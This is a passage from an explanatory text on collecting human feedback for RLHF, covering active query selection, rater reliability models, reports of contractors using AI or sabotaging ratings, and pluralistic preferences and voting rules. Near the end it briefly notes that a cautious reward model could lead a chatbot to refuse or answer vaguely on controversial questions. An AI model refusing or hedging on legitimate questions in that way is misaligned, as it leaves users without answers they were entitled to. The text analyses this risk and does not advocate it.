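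Suppose there are two features, length and politeness, and earlier comparisons have provided 10 units of information about length and 1 about politeness. The determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. One more unit about length would raise it to 11, while one more about politeness would raise it to 20, so D-optimal design selects a pair of answers that differ in politeness. A related method, G-optimal design, reduces the largest remaining uncertainty about any pair.

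Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that both methods can waste labels if the goal is to predict which answer people prefer. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second could still have the wrong sign. Zhao and Jun's simpler method subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error, which gives −0.5 and 0.3, and selects the pair with the higher result for labeling.

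They prove that this can save many labels. For example, 99 of 100 unrelated pairs might have a true difference of 1, and the last a difference of 0.1. G-optimal design spreads its labels almost evenly across the pairs until it has resolved the hardest one, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 100 ÷ 0.1², or 10,000, labels. Zhao and Jun's method stops collecting labels for each easy pair once the winner is clear, so it needs only 100 + 1 ÷ 0.1², or 200, on the same basis.

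A more elaborate version of their method has a general guarantee on the number of labels, which depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is. They show that the main term in this guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible if the true differences aren't too large. The proofs assume a fixed list of pairs, a linear reward and answers that follow a single Bradley–Terry model. The guaranteed version also has to ask raters all its main-phase questions again at the end, because its confidence formula doesn't hold for questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

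Under this theory, the best pairs to ask about are close calls, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback did best with pairs that had an obvious winner. The two have different goals. Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair, and the remaining errors are in the close calls. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so it works better when the two answers clearly differ and the label is unlikely to be wrong.

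### What RLHF adds to the classic problem

A good query in RLHF should be about behaviour that the policy will produce, but a high uncertainty score doesn't ensure that. InfoMax, for example, tended to select answers from erratic models. ActiveUltraFeedback doesn't solve this problem, because its answers come from thirty other models, not the policy being trained.

People must also be able to answer the query. Information gain helps because it favours pairs for which the individual reward models make confident predictions, as two of the three did for pair B, and such pairs often differ in some visible way. But the models' confidence does not indicate how long a person would need to read two legal opinions, or whether they could judge them.

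Finally, queries shouldn't repeat one another. If a system scores every possible pair and sends the top 64 to raters, many of those pairs may be so similar that labeling one makes the others redundant. ActiveUltraFeedback reduces repetition by taking only one pair per prompt, though it can still choose pairs from similar prompts. Random selection provides variety automatically, which helps explain why it is so hard to beat.

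### Active and random selection since 2017

In the 2017 experiment, choosing comparisons by disagreement had already worked worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using demonstrations and comparisons, and picked clips at random because choosing by disagreement had not clearly helped.

Double Thompson sampling worked best in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), in which Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind improved a reward model while leaving the policy unchanged. That needn't conflict with the method's failure in ActiveUltraFeedback. The DeepMind team used its reward model to pick the best of the policy's answers, which is close to the problem that dueling-bandit methods solve.

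Some of the same researchers then trained the policy as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates sixteen answers to each prompt, and an ensemble's uncertainty helps determine which two are compared. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers expect one million labels to be as effective as one billion under offline RLHF.

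Even the tenfold saving isn't due to query selection alone. The offline method compared answers from the starting policy only, while the new system could update both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. The new system also added a small positive number to the training signal, which kept performance from collapsing partway through training. A fair test of query selection would compare it with random pairs in the same online system, but the tenfold figure comes from a comparison with the offline method.

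*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection within the same online system. Policies with up to 7 billion parameters were trained by DPO on their own latest answers. The active method chose the prompts for which the policy's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

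Active selection did help in one case, when the researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on general tests fell by an average of about 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Like DRTS, this method looks for large differences in quality. The results may differ because DRTS could choose among answers from thirty models of very different ability, while Oh and colleagues' method had only one policy's answers, which were probably much more alike. The study tested only one active method, so it can't rule out better ones.

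*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on robotics and other control tasks. Each system could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. With simulated labels, choosing questions by information gain was significantly better than choosing them at random for three of the five methods. For the researchers' own method, the difference was too small to be conclusive, and for the remaining method, active selection was slightly worse on average. Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy was less effective, and neither improved on random selection for the two strongest methods.

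The researchers then switched to labels from crowd workers. None of the five active versions beat its random counterpart.

### How far simulated raters explain the gains

Simulated raters cost little and make experiments repeatable, but they can make active selection look better than it is. Asghari and colleagues' simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored each answer, converted the two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used that probability to choose an answer at random. The learner used the same formula, so its model of rater error was exactly right. Asghari and colleagues also used the simulator to evaluate the finished policy, so the test couldn't detect differences between the simulator's preferences and people's.

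Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, show how favourable such conditions can be. They gave 100 items hidden scores and simulated every comparison. Their method pairs items with similar results, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. Yet if p is the average prediction, the method's measure of information, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for both pair A and pair B, so it doesn't distinguish them. The measure works here because each item has one fixed score and the noise follows a known pattern, so comparing items with similar scores is a sensible way to sort them.

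Human raters differ from these simulators in ways that matter most when queries are carefully chosen. They may tire, guess when two answers are hard to tell apart, or disagree. Suppose some crowd workers prefer a robot that walks fast and others prefer one that walks smoothly. Reward models trained on a few of their answers will make different predictions about pairs in which one robot is faster and the other smoother. An active learner may therefore keep asking about such pairs, although each answer mainly depends on which worker happened to reply. Zhou and Biyik suspect that disagreement among the workers explains their result. But every method they tried, including random selection, predicted the crowd's choices poorly, so the experiment is weak evidence about query selection.

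Simulation can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't always favour active selection. Oh and colleagues used automatic judges throughout and found almost no benefit, and the disappointing 2017 test used synthetic labels. Zhao and Jun's simpler method also did well with human labels. They took a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, hid the labels and revealed them in batches of 50 chosen by the algorithm. Over 50 runs, their method predicted people's other choices more accurately than random selection and four other active methods did.

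This is the best evidence here that active selection can work with human judgements, but the test was an easy one. The learner adjusted only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. People had already answered every question in the pool, so the algorithm could not choose one that raters were unable to answer. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward model to pick the best of eight answers from another language model, but they didn't train a policy on it. None of these studies paid people to answer questions chosen by an algorithm while a language model learned from their replies, so the one-sixth figure still measures only how many labels a developer can save when Qwen is the judge.

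## OpenAI's contract raters: human feedback as crowdsourced work

A language model supplied the labels in ActiveUltraFeedback, but OpenAI still pays large numbers of people to judge its chatbot's answers. In September 2026, Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media published two articles about these raters, drawing on internal documents and interviews with contractors. Some raters had been using AI to do the work. One rater, who had worked on several companies' models, sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose.

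### What the documents show and what workers say

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique its replies. Internal documents show that they train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they see a summary of the user's stored "memories", which sometimes reveals earlier uses of ChatGPT and where in the world the person may live. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but acknowledges that some get through. It states on its help page that outside service providers may access chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out.

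The second article was Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). According to one internal document, OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Another has rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI, even for translation, or AI-detection software, which is unreliable according to the document. They also may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide.

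The evidence on how often contractors break the rules is much weaker. Three people working on OpenAI projects spoke anonymously to Cox, and two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work.

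A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too.

Mercor, which supplies contractors and had employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts ban using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), a digest of the article.

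### Majority votes, agreement and test questions

The simplest way to reconcile several raters' answers to the same question is to take the majority. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better of two responses, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five raters, it is right 84% of the time.

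This also gives a rough idea of the damage saboteurs can do. If one rater in ten always picks the answer they think is worse, a five-person majority is right 78% of the time instead of 84%. If that tenth of the raters choose at random, the majority is right 81% of the time. So the fourth contractor had a point about the other raters, but only if the developer collects several labels per question, which Stiennon's team usually didn't do.

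Developers rarely know the true answers, so they often report the rate at which raters agree. If two raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree 58% of the time (49% both right, 9% both wrong). Under the same assumption, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would mean that each was right about 84% of the time. Agreement also depends on the question. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student raters agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless.

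Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each flag a random tenth of answers as harmful will agree 82% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for the two people flagging at random. It is 0.16 for the raters who agree 58% of the time, because their chance agreement is 50%.

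Another check is to mix in test questions whose answers the designers have already decided. Judging one rater takes many of these questions. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, about 6% of raters who guess would pass, while 39% of raters who are right 70% of the time would fail. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, those figures drop to about 3% and 1%.

Test questions work best when there is a right answer. If raters are asked which poem is better, test questions measure their agreement with the designers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the use of such checks, and the removal of raters who give too many unexpected answers, among the choices that developers have to make. Developers' technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all.

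### Dawid–Skene: estimating truth and error together

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene found a way to estimate raters' error rates without test questions. If the true answers were known, it would be easy to count each rater's mistakes. If each rater's error rates were known, it would be easy to work out which answers were probably true. Their method alternates between the two:

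1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Count how often each rater matches it.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each possible true answer to every question.
4. Recount each rater's successes and mistakes using those probabilities, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

For step 3, let C_j(t, k) be the chance that rater j answers k when the truth is t, and let π_t be how common t is overall. If rater 1 answered k₁, rater 2 answered k₂ and so on, then:

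P(truth is t) is proportional to π_t × C₁(t, k₁) × C₂(t, k₂) × …

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 47 pairs. Ann is outvoted on 11, and Ben and Cal on 21 each. If we treat the majority's choice as correct, Ann is right 89% of the time and Ben and Cal 79%. For simplicity, assume that each rater's accuracy doesn't depend on which answer is better, and that either answer in a pair is equally likely to be better.

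When Ann is outvoted on a pair, the weight for her answer is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039, and the weight for the other answer is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. This gives her a 36% chance of being right, whereas the majority vote counted her as wrong. Recounting with these probabilities lowers the estimated accuracy of Ben and Cal to about 75% and leaves Ann's at 88%. On the third pass, Ann's lone vote becomes slightly more likely to be right than the other two together.

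After a few dozen passes, the accuracy estimates settle at 95% for Ann and 70% for Ben and Cal, which gives Ann a 78% chance of being right when the others outvote her. If those estimates are correct, choosing the likelier answer gives the correct one on 95% of pairs, compared with 89% for majority voting. Ann's estimate is higher because she agrees with each of the others on 68 pairs, while Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 58.

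The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Suppose Cal tends to click on whichever answer appears first, choosing it 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. His vote for the first answer is then weak evidence that it is better, at odds of 0.9 to 0.6, but his vote for the second is strong evidence, at 0.4 to 0.1.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them specialists. Each rater could choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The average estimated reliability was 0.65, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest estimates were mainly for raters who had labelled very few comparisons, so a low estimate alone would be a poor reason to dismiss a rater.

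They then used the estimates in DPO training. They discarded the 29% of pairs whose most likely true label was a tie, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote. They also gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. When raters were equally reliable, a pair with a unanimous vote counted about 1.7 times as much as one with a three-to-two vote.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On a harder set of questions, it rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen model improved less on the first test and did slightly worse on the second. The gains are small, and language models judged the tests.

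Dawid–Skene relies on more assumptions than majority voting. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, point out that it can lose accuracy when those assumptions fail, while majority voting is more robust. The key assumption is that, given the true label, raters make their mistakes independently. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption on the grounds that crowd workers generally don't know one another and often live far apart, so they don't influence each other.

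### When raters consult the same chatbot

Raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot break that assumption even if they never communicate. If three raters all copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, and paying more raters who do the same doesn't make it more accurate.

Even if only some raters copy, they can reduce or erase the gain from a majority vote. With three raters, two who copy always form the majority, so the whole gain disappears. If two out of five copy and the other three are honest, the majority is right 78% of the time, no better than three honest raters alone.

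Worse, copying looks like good work. Suppose Ben and Cal copy the chatbot, Ann judges for herself, and all three are right 70% of the time. Ben and Cal always agree, so Dawid–Skene starts by rating them 100% accurate and Ann 58%. These ratings don't change, because the method counts every disagreement as Ann's mistake. A developer who removed the lowest scorer would remove Ann, the only one who had read the answers.

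All three would get the same score on test questions. But if the chatbot were right 80% of the time, Ben and Cal would do better than Ann on these questions too. Their labels would then be more accurate than hers, though the developer could have got the same labels from the chatbot for much less money. The labels would also share the chatbot's biases. If it favours long answers, so will every rater who copies it, and the reward model will learn to favour them.

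Reviewers at OpenAI's suppliers look for repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. The first two can appear only in written feedback. A comparison is a single click, so reviewers can check only the timing and the pattern of choices.

The best-known measurements of AI use by crowd workers are from 2023 and concern writing. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated, from keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text, that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made copying and pasting harder. The summaries written with AI were good but unusually alike. Neither study covered workers who compare answers, and chatbots have become far more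 common since.

### Reliability weights in the reward model

A developer can also allow for unreliable raters while training the reward model. The usual way is to give each rater j a weight w_j in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = exp(w_j × R_A) ÷ (exp(w_j × R_A) + exp(w_j × R_B))

This weight is the β of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, with a separate value for each rater. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater with a weight of 2 should choose A 88% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.2 only 55% of the time.

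Training estimates the weights and the rewards together. If the rater with a weight of 2 unexpectedly chooses B, the loss pushes the difference between the two rewards down 16 times as hard as it would if the rater with a weight of 0.2 made the same choice. Doubling every weight and halving every reward would give the same predictions, so the developer has to set the scale, for example by making the weights average 1.

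CrowdBT, a 2013 method described in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), instead gives each worker a probability η of answering according to the ordinary formula and a probability 1 − η of answering the opposite way. At η = 0.5 the answers are random and the method ignores them. Somebody who always picked the worst answer would have an η near 0, so the method would reverse their choices and learn from them. The contractor who spoke to Cox would be harder to learn from, because mixing random choices with deliberately bad ones pushes η towards 0.5. CrowdBT also can't distinguish a bias, such as always clicking on the left, from guessing.

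Giving each rater a single reliability weight is often too crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that the same person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. A careful rater can also receive a low weight because their preferences differ from the majority's.

All these methods require a record of who gave each label, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets don't reliably include one. When Huang and colleagues tried their method on a second dataset, which lacked rater identities, they had to treat all the labels listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on.

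### Choosing the rater as well as the question

A system can use estimates of raters' reliability to decide whom to ask. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. A sequential method picks the query first, then ranks the raters for it. A joint method scores every query-rater pair, often by multiplying the usefulness of the query by the rater's expected performance.

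Simple multiplication can miss part of how a rater's weight affects the information in a comparison. In the information matrix used for D-optimal design, a comparison by rater j contributes w_j² × p(1 − p) × zzᵀ, where p also depends on the rater's weight. For a very close pair, p is 0.5 for every rater, so a rater with a weight of 2 contributes four times as much as one with a weight of 1 and is worth up to four times the pay.

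If the rewards differ by 3, the less reliable rater's reply adds more, about 0.045 units compared with 0.010. The more reliable rater is almost certain to choose the better answer, so her reply adds little, while the other rater's occasional mistakes give some idea of how large the difference is. Under this model, a developer should save the most reliable raters for the hardest pairs.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose both conversations and raters, and lets a rater's reliability vary with the subject. In its experiments, choosing both gave more accurate reward estimates than choosing only the conversations, only the raters, or neither (random selection).

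A system that always asks the rater who seems best may never discover a better one if its early estimates are wrong, as *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) warns. Some methods therefore occasionally ask other raters.

### Pay, time limits and instructions

Reliability also depends on the job, although the statistics treat it as a property of the person. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, including people who rate search results. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time.

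More than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A trade union helped run the survey, and the answers are workers' own opinions. Nobody checked the labels, so the survey only makes it plausible that bad conditions produce bad labels.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a rater's judgments were affected by tiredness or by what they had just been reading, because preference datasets usually don't record either. If a rater's standards slip in the eighth hour, the slip looks like random noise or a genuine change of preference in the data.

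Time limits also give workers a reason to use a chatbot. The worker with the termination letter told Cox, "I just needed a little boost". A developer that pays per task and measures speed rewards chatbot use, even though its contracts forbid it.

Better instructions are a cheaper way to improve ratings than higher pay. For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting feedback on robots and games, an expert labelled five examples of each task and explained the reasoning in detail. Raters of Atari games also had to play for at least ten minutes before they started rating. These steps were meant to give all raters the same understanding of the goal, which helps even careful raters.

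### Crowd workers and specialists

AI companies also hire people for what they know. Mercor calls its contractors experts, and some assignments in OpenAI's feedback projects reportedly pay more than $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters who have trained models for Meta.

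On easy questions, specialists may not be worth the extra cost. Three ordinary raters at $15 an hour cost $45 an hour together, and if each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. A specialist at $50 an hour, working at the same speed, would have to be right more than 78% of the time to justify the higher cost.

Majority voting can fail on hard questions, because it only helps when each rater is right more than half the time. Suppose two chatbot answers cite legal cases, and the more convincing answer cites a made-up case. If ordinary raters choose correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. Adding raters makes the label less reliable, whereas one lawyer could look up the cases and identify the fake.

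But a developer who pays for a specialist often can't afford a second one to check the first. If the lawyer asks a chatbot whether the cases are real, the developer may have no other label to compare with hers.

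## PRISM: raters who want different things

Majority voting and Dawid–Skene assume that each question has a right answer and that a rater who gives another one has made a mistake. That makes sense when one of two chatbot answers cites a made-up legal case, but less so when the question is whether abortion is wrong, because two careful raters can disagree without either making a mistake. To study such disagreements, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, along with a detailed profile of each person (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

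### Who took part and what they did

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Participants had to speak English and earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work. At least 300 participants in the UK and 300 in the US roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the team ran 33 separate national studies so that a few countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate.

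Participants first completed a survey about their background and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it was for the chatbot to reflect their values averaged 54 and varied much more.

Each participant then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the participant, and two were about a subject that divided their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Participants got no definition of a good answer, unlike OpenAI's raters, who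 had been told what to look for.

### How the rankings changed

The researchers ranked the models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. Mistral 7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. A small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US. The rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

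Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because rankings also varied a lot between random groups of 100 participants. People chose their own questions, so a model could do badly in one region because people there asked about topics it had little information about. PRISM partly addressed this by looking at near-identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed among people who had entered nearly the same prompt.

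PRISM also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone, based on their average ratings. Using 100 white Americans instead of a representative group raised average satisfaction across the US sample but left non-white participants worse off. No model satisfied most people, and even the most popular one in the US was the participant's first choice in only 45% of its appearances, usually alongside three others.

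### Larger and newer datasets

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. If a user said they were struggling with a loss, for instance, one answer might offer religious comfort and another say that healing takes time.

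People's choices varied widely within every country, though most people were near the middle of each scale. Some of this variation is due to chance, since each person's scores on the two main scales came from only about 14 choices. But 21 language models answering the same prompts in English varied far less. Their answers almost always favored secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

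This uniformity limits what raters can teach. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious rater cannot show a preference for anything else. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards particular values using PRISM's prompts and original answers, but the trained models did little better than chance against the untrained ones. When they instead had one model write four answers together and told it to make them "represent diverse values", models trained on these answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment tested the candidate answers, not human raters.

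The team then used such varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, but at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the Community Alignment prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement directly.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) criticise both datasets for their narrow coverage. Over 65% of PRISM's participants are white, and over 40% come from the UK or US. PLURAL draws on a long-running international survey of values, with 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a response the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

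Training a model on one country's comparisons moved its answers closer to that country's profile from a separate study of cultural values, reducing the error by up to 27.7%. People in India, Brazil and Japan also found the trained models' answers more typical of their country. However, the researchers chose the prompts on which the models differed most, and they asked people which answers were typical, not which they preferred. No respondent checked the preferences that the language models had written for them.

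### Disagreement that looks like error

Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B. Perhaps they all think A is slightly better but are inconsistent, so each of them would pick it 60% of the time. Or perhaps 60% of them would always pick A and 40% would always pick B. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same gap between the scores either way:

ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41

Averaging the ratings of inconsistent raters removes the noise and leaves the opinion they share. But if the raters have fixed and opposite preferences, averaging produces a mild preference for one option that none of them holds.

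Training the policy then widens the gap. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the best policy under a KL penalty gives A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. When β is 0.02, practically everyone gets A, including the 40% who always prefer B.

Asking the same people again would tell the two cases apart. Inconsistent raters would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while raters with fixed preferences would always repeat it. One comparison per person is not enough to work out how preferences are distributed across a population, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that two are enough under some conditions.

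### How much each group cares

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to low-income students. That information could be crucial for a poorer student. But when the company trains the chatbot on users' preferences, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

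Suppose leaving out the grants benefits the 80% of students who are well off by 1 each and harms the others by 10 each. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the students are better off overall if the chatbot mentions the grants. But if each student picks the answer that suits them, 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grants out. The figure would also be 80% if the poorer students were harmed by only 1 each.

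One person's inconsistency can reveal how strongly they feel, but pooling many people's answers obscures this. If each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the well-off students favour leaving out the grants 73% of the time and the poorer students almost never do. Overall, 58% of comparisons still favour leaving out the grants, although that option is worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

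They call the students' income hidden context, information that affects people's answers but that the reward model never receives. A rater's instructions or mood can also be hidden context. PRISM's slider records strength of feeling, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are hard to compare between people, since one person's 60 may be another's 80.

### A reward model as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count instead of their average benefit. The Borda count is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. An option's total is the number of one-to-one comparisons it wins across all voters.

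Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters, who could be raters ranking three chatbot answers:

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If every rater compares every pair, C wins 25 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. The reward model therefore scores C highest. Only six raters put C first, but only four put it last.

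This happens because training with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts each answer's score until the formula predicts as many wins for that answer as it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores end up in the same order as the win counts.

The result assumes that the comparisons cover all pairs evenly and that the model can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters for every answer, which can make their rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

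### What other voting rules would do

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, offers many alternatives to the Borda count. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first. With the same 23 rankings, each answer wins under one of the three rules.

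In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that always produces a consistent group ranking can meet all three of these conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks A against B using only people's views of A and B, and no single person dictates the result.

The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly object to. That can be useful on divisive subjects, but critics say it rewards blandness. It is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models often produce. If the developer adds a paraphrase of C that raters like exactly as much as C, B now wins 37 comparisons, while C and its paraphrase win 36.5 each on average, so B comes first. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure resemblance.

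Raters can also gain by lying. If two of the nine who favour B pretend to like A more than C, the original totals change to 24 for B, 23 for C and 22 for A, so B wins. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards lying. Contractors who never use the chatbot may have little reason to lie, but users whose ratings shape their own chatbot might.

Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, so it doesn't have to pick one winner. In the example, the policy would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Halpern and colleagues report that, if the only data are anonymous comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this method gives the best possible guarantee against a large loss in average benefit. However, two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers.

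### Remedies and what they cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. Suppose one answer's scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary reward model ranks the first higher. A cautious developer could compare the scores each answer exceeds 99% of the time, about −3.2 and 0.5, and choose the second.

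They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and a cautious model with distributions did so 13% of the time. The cautious model was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary one. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with either reward model.

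A distribution shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who disagrees or why. Caution could also let a minority block any clear answer to a controversial question, so that the chatbot refuses or says something vague. PRISM's participants rated refusals significantly lower.

Separate reward models for different groups would let the 60% who prefer A get A and the 40% who prefer B get B. But each group has to supply enough comparisons, and the developer has to decide what the groups are. Nationality is a crude guide, because people varied so much within each country in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. If the system can't tell which group a user belongs to, it could give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Only 52% of users would then get the answer they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone got A, although people who ask often would see both answers.

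Separate systems can also divide people unnecessarily. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals might conflict.

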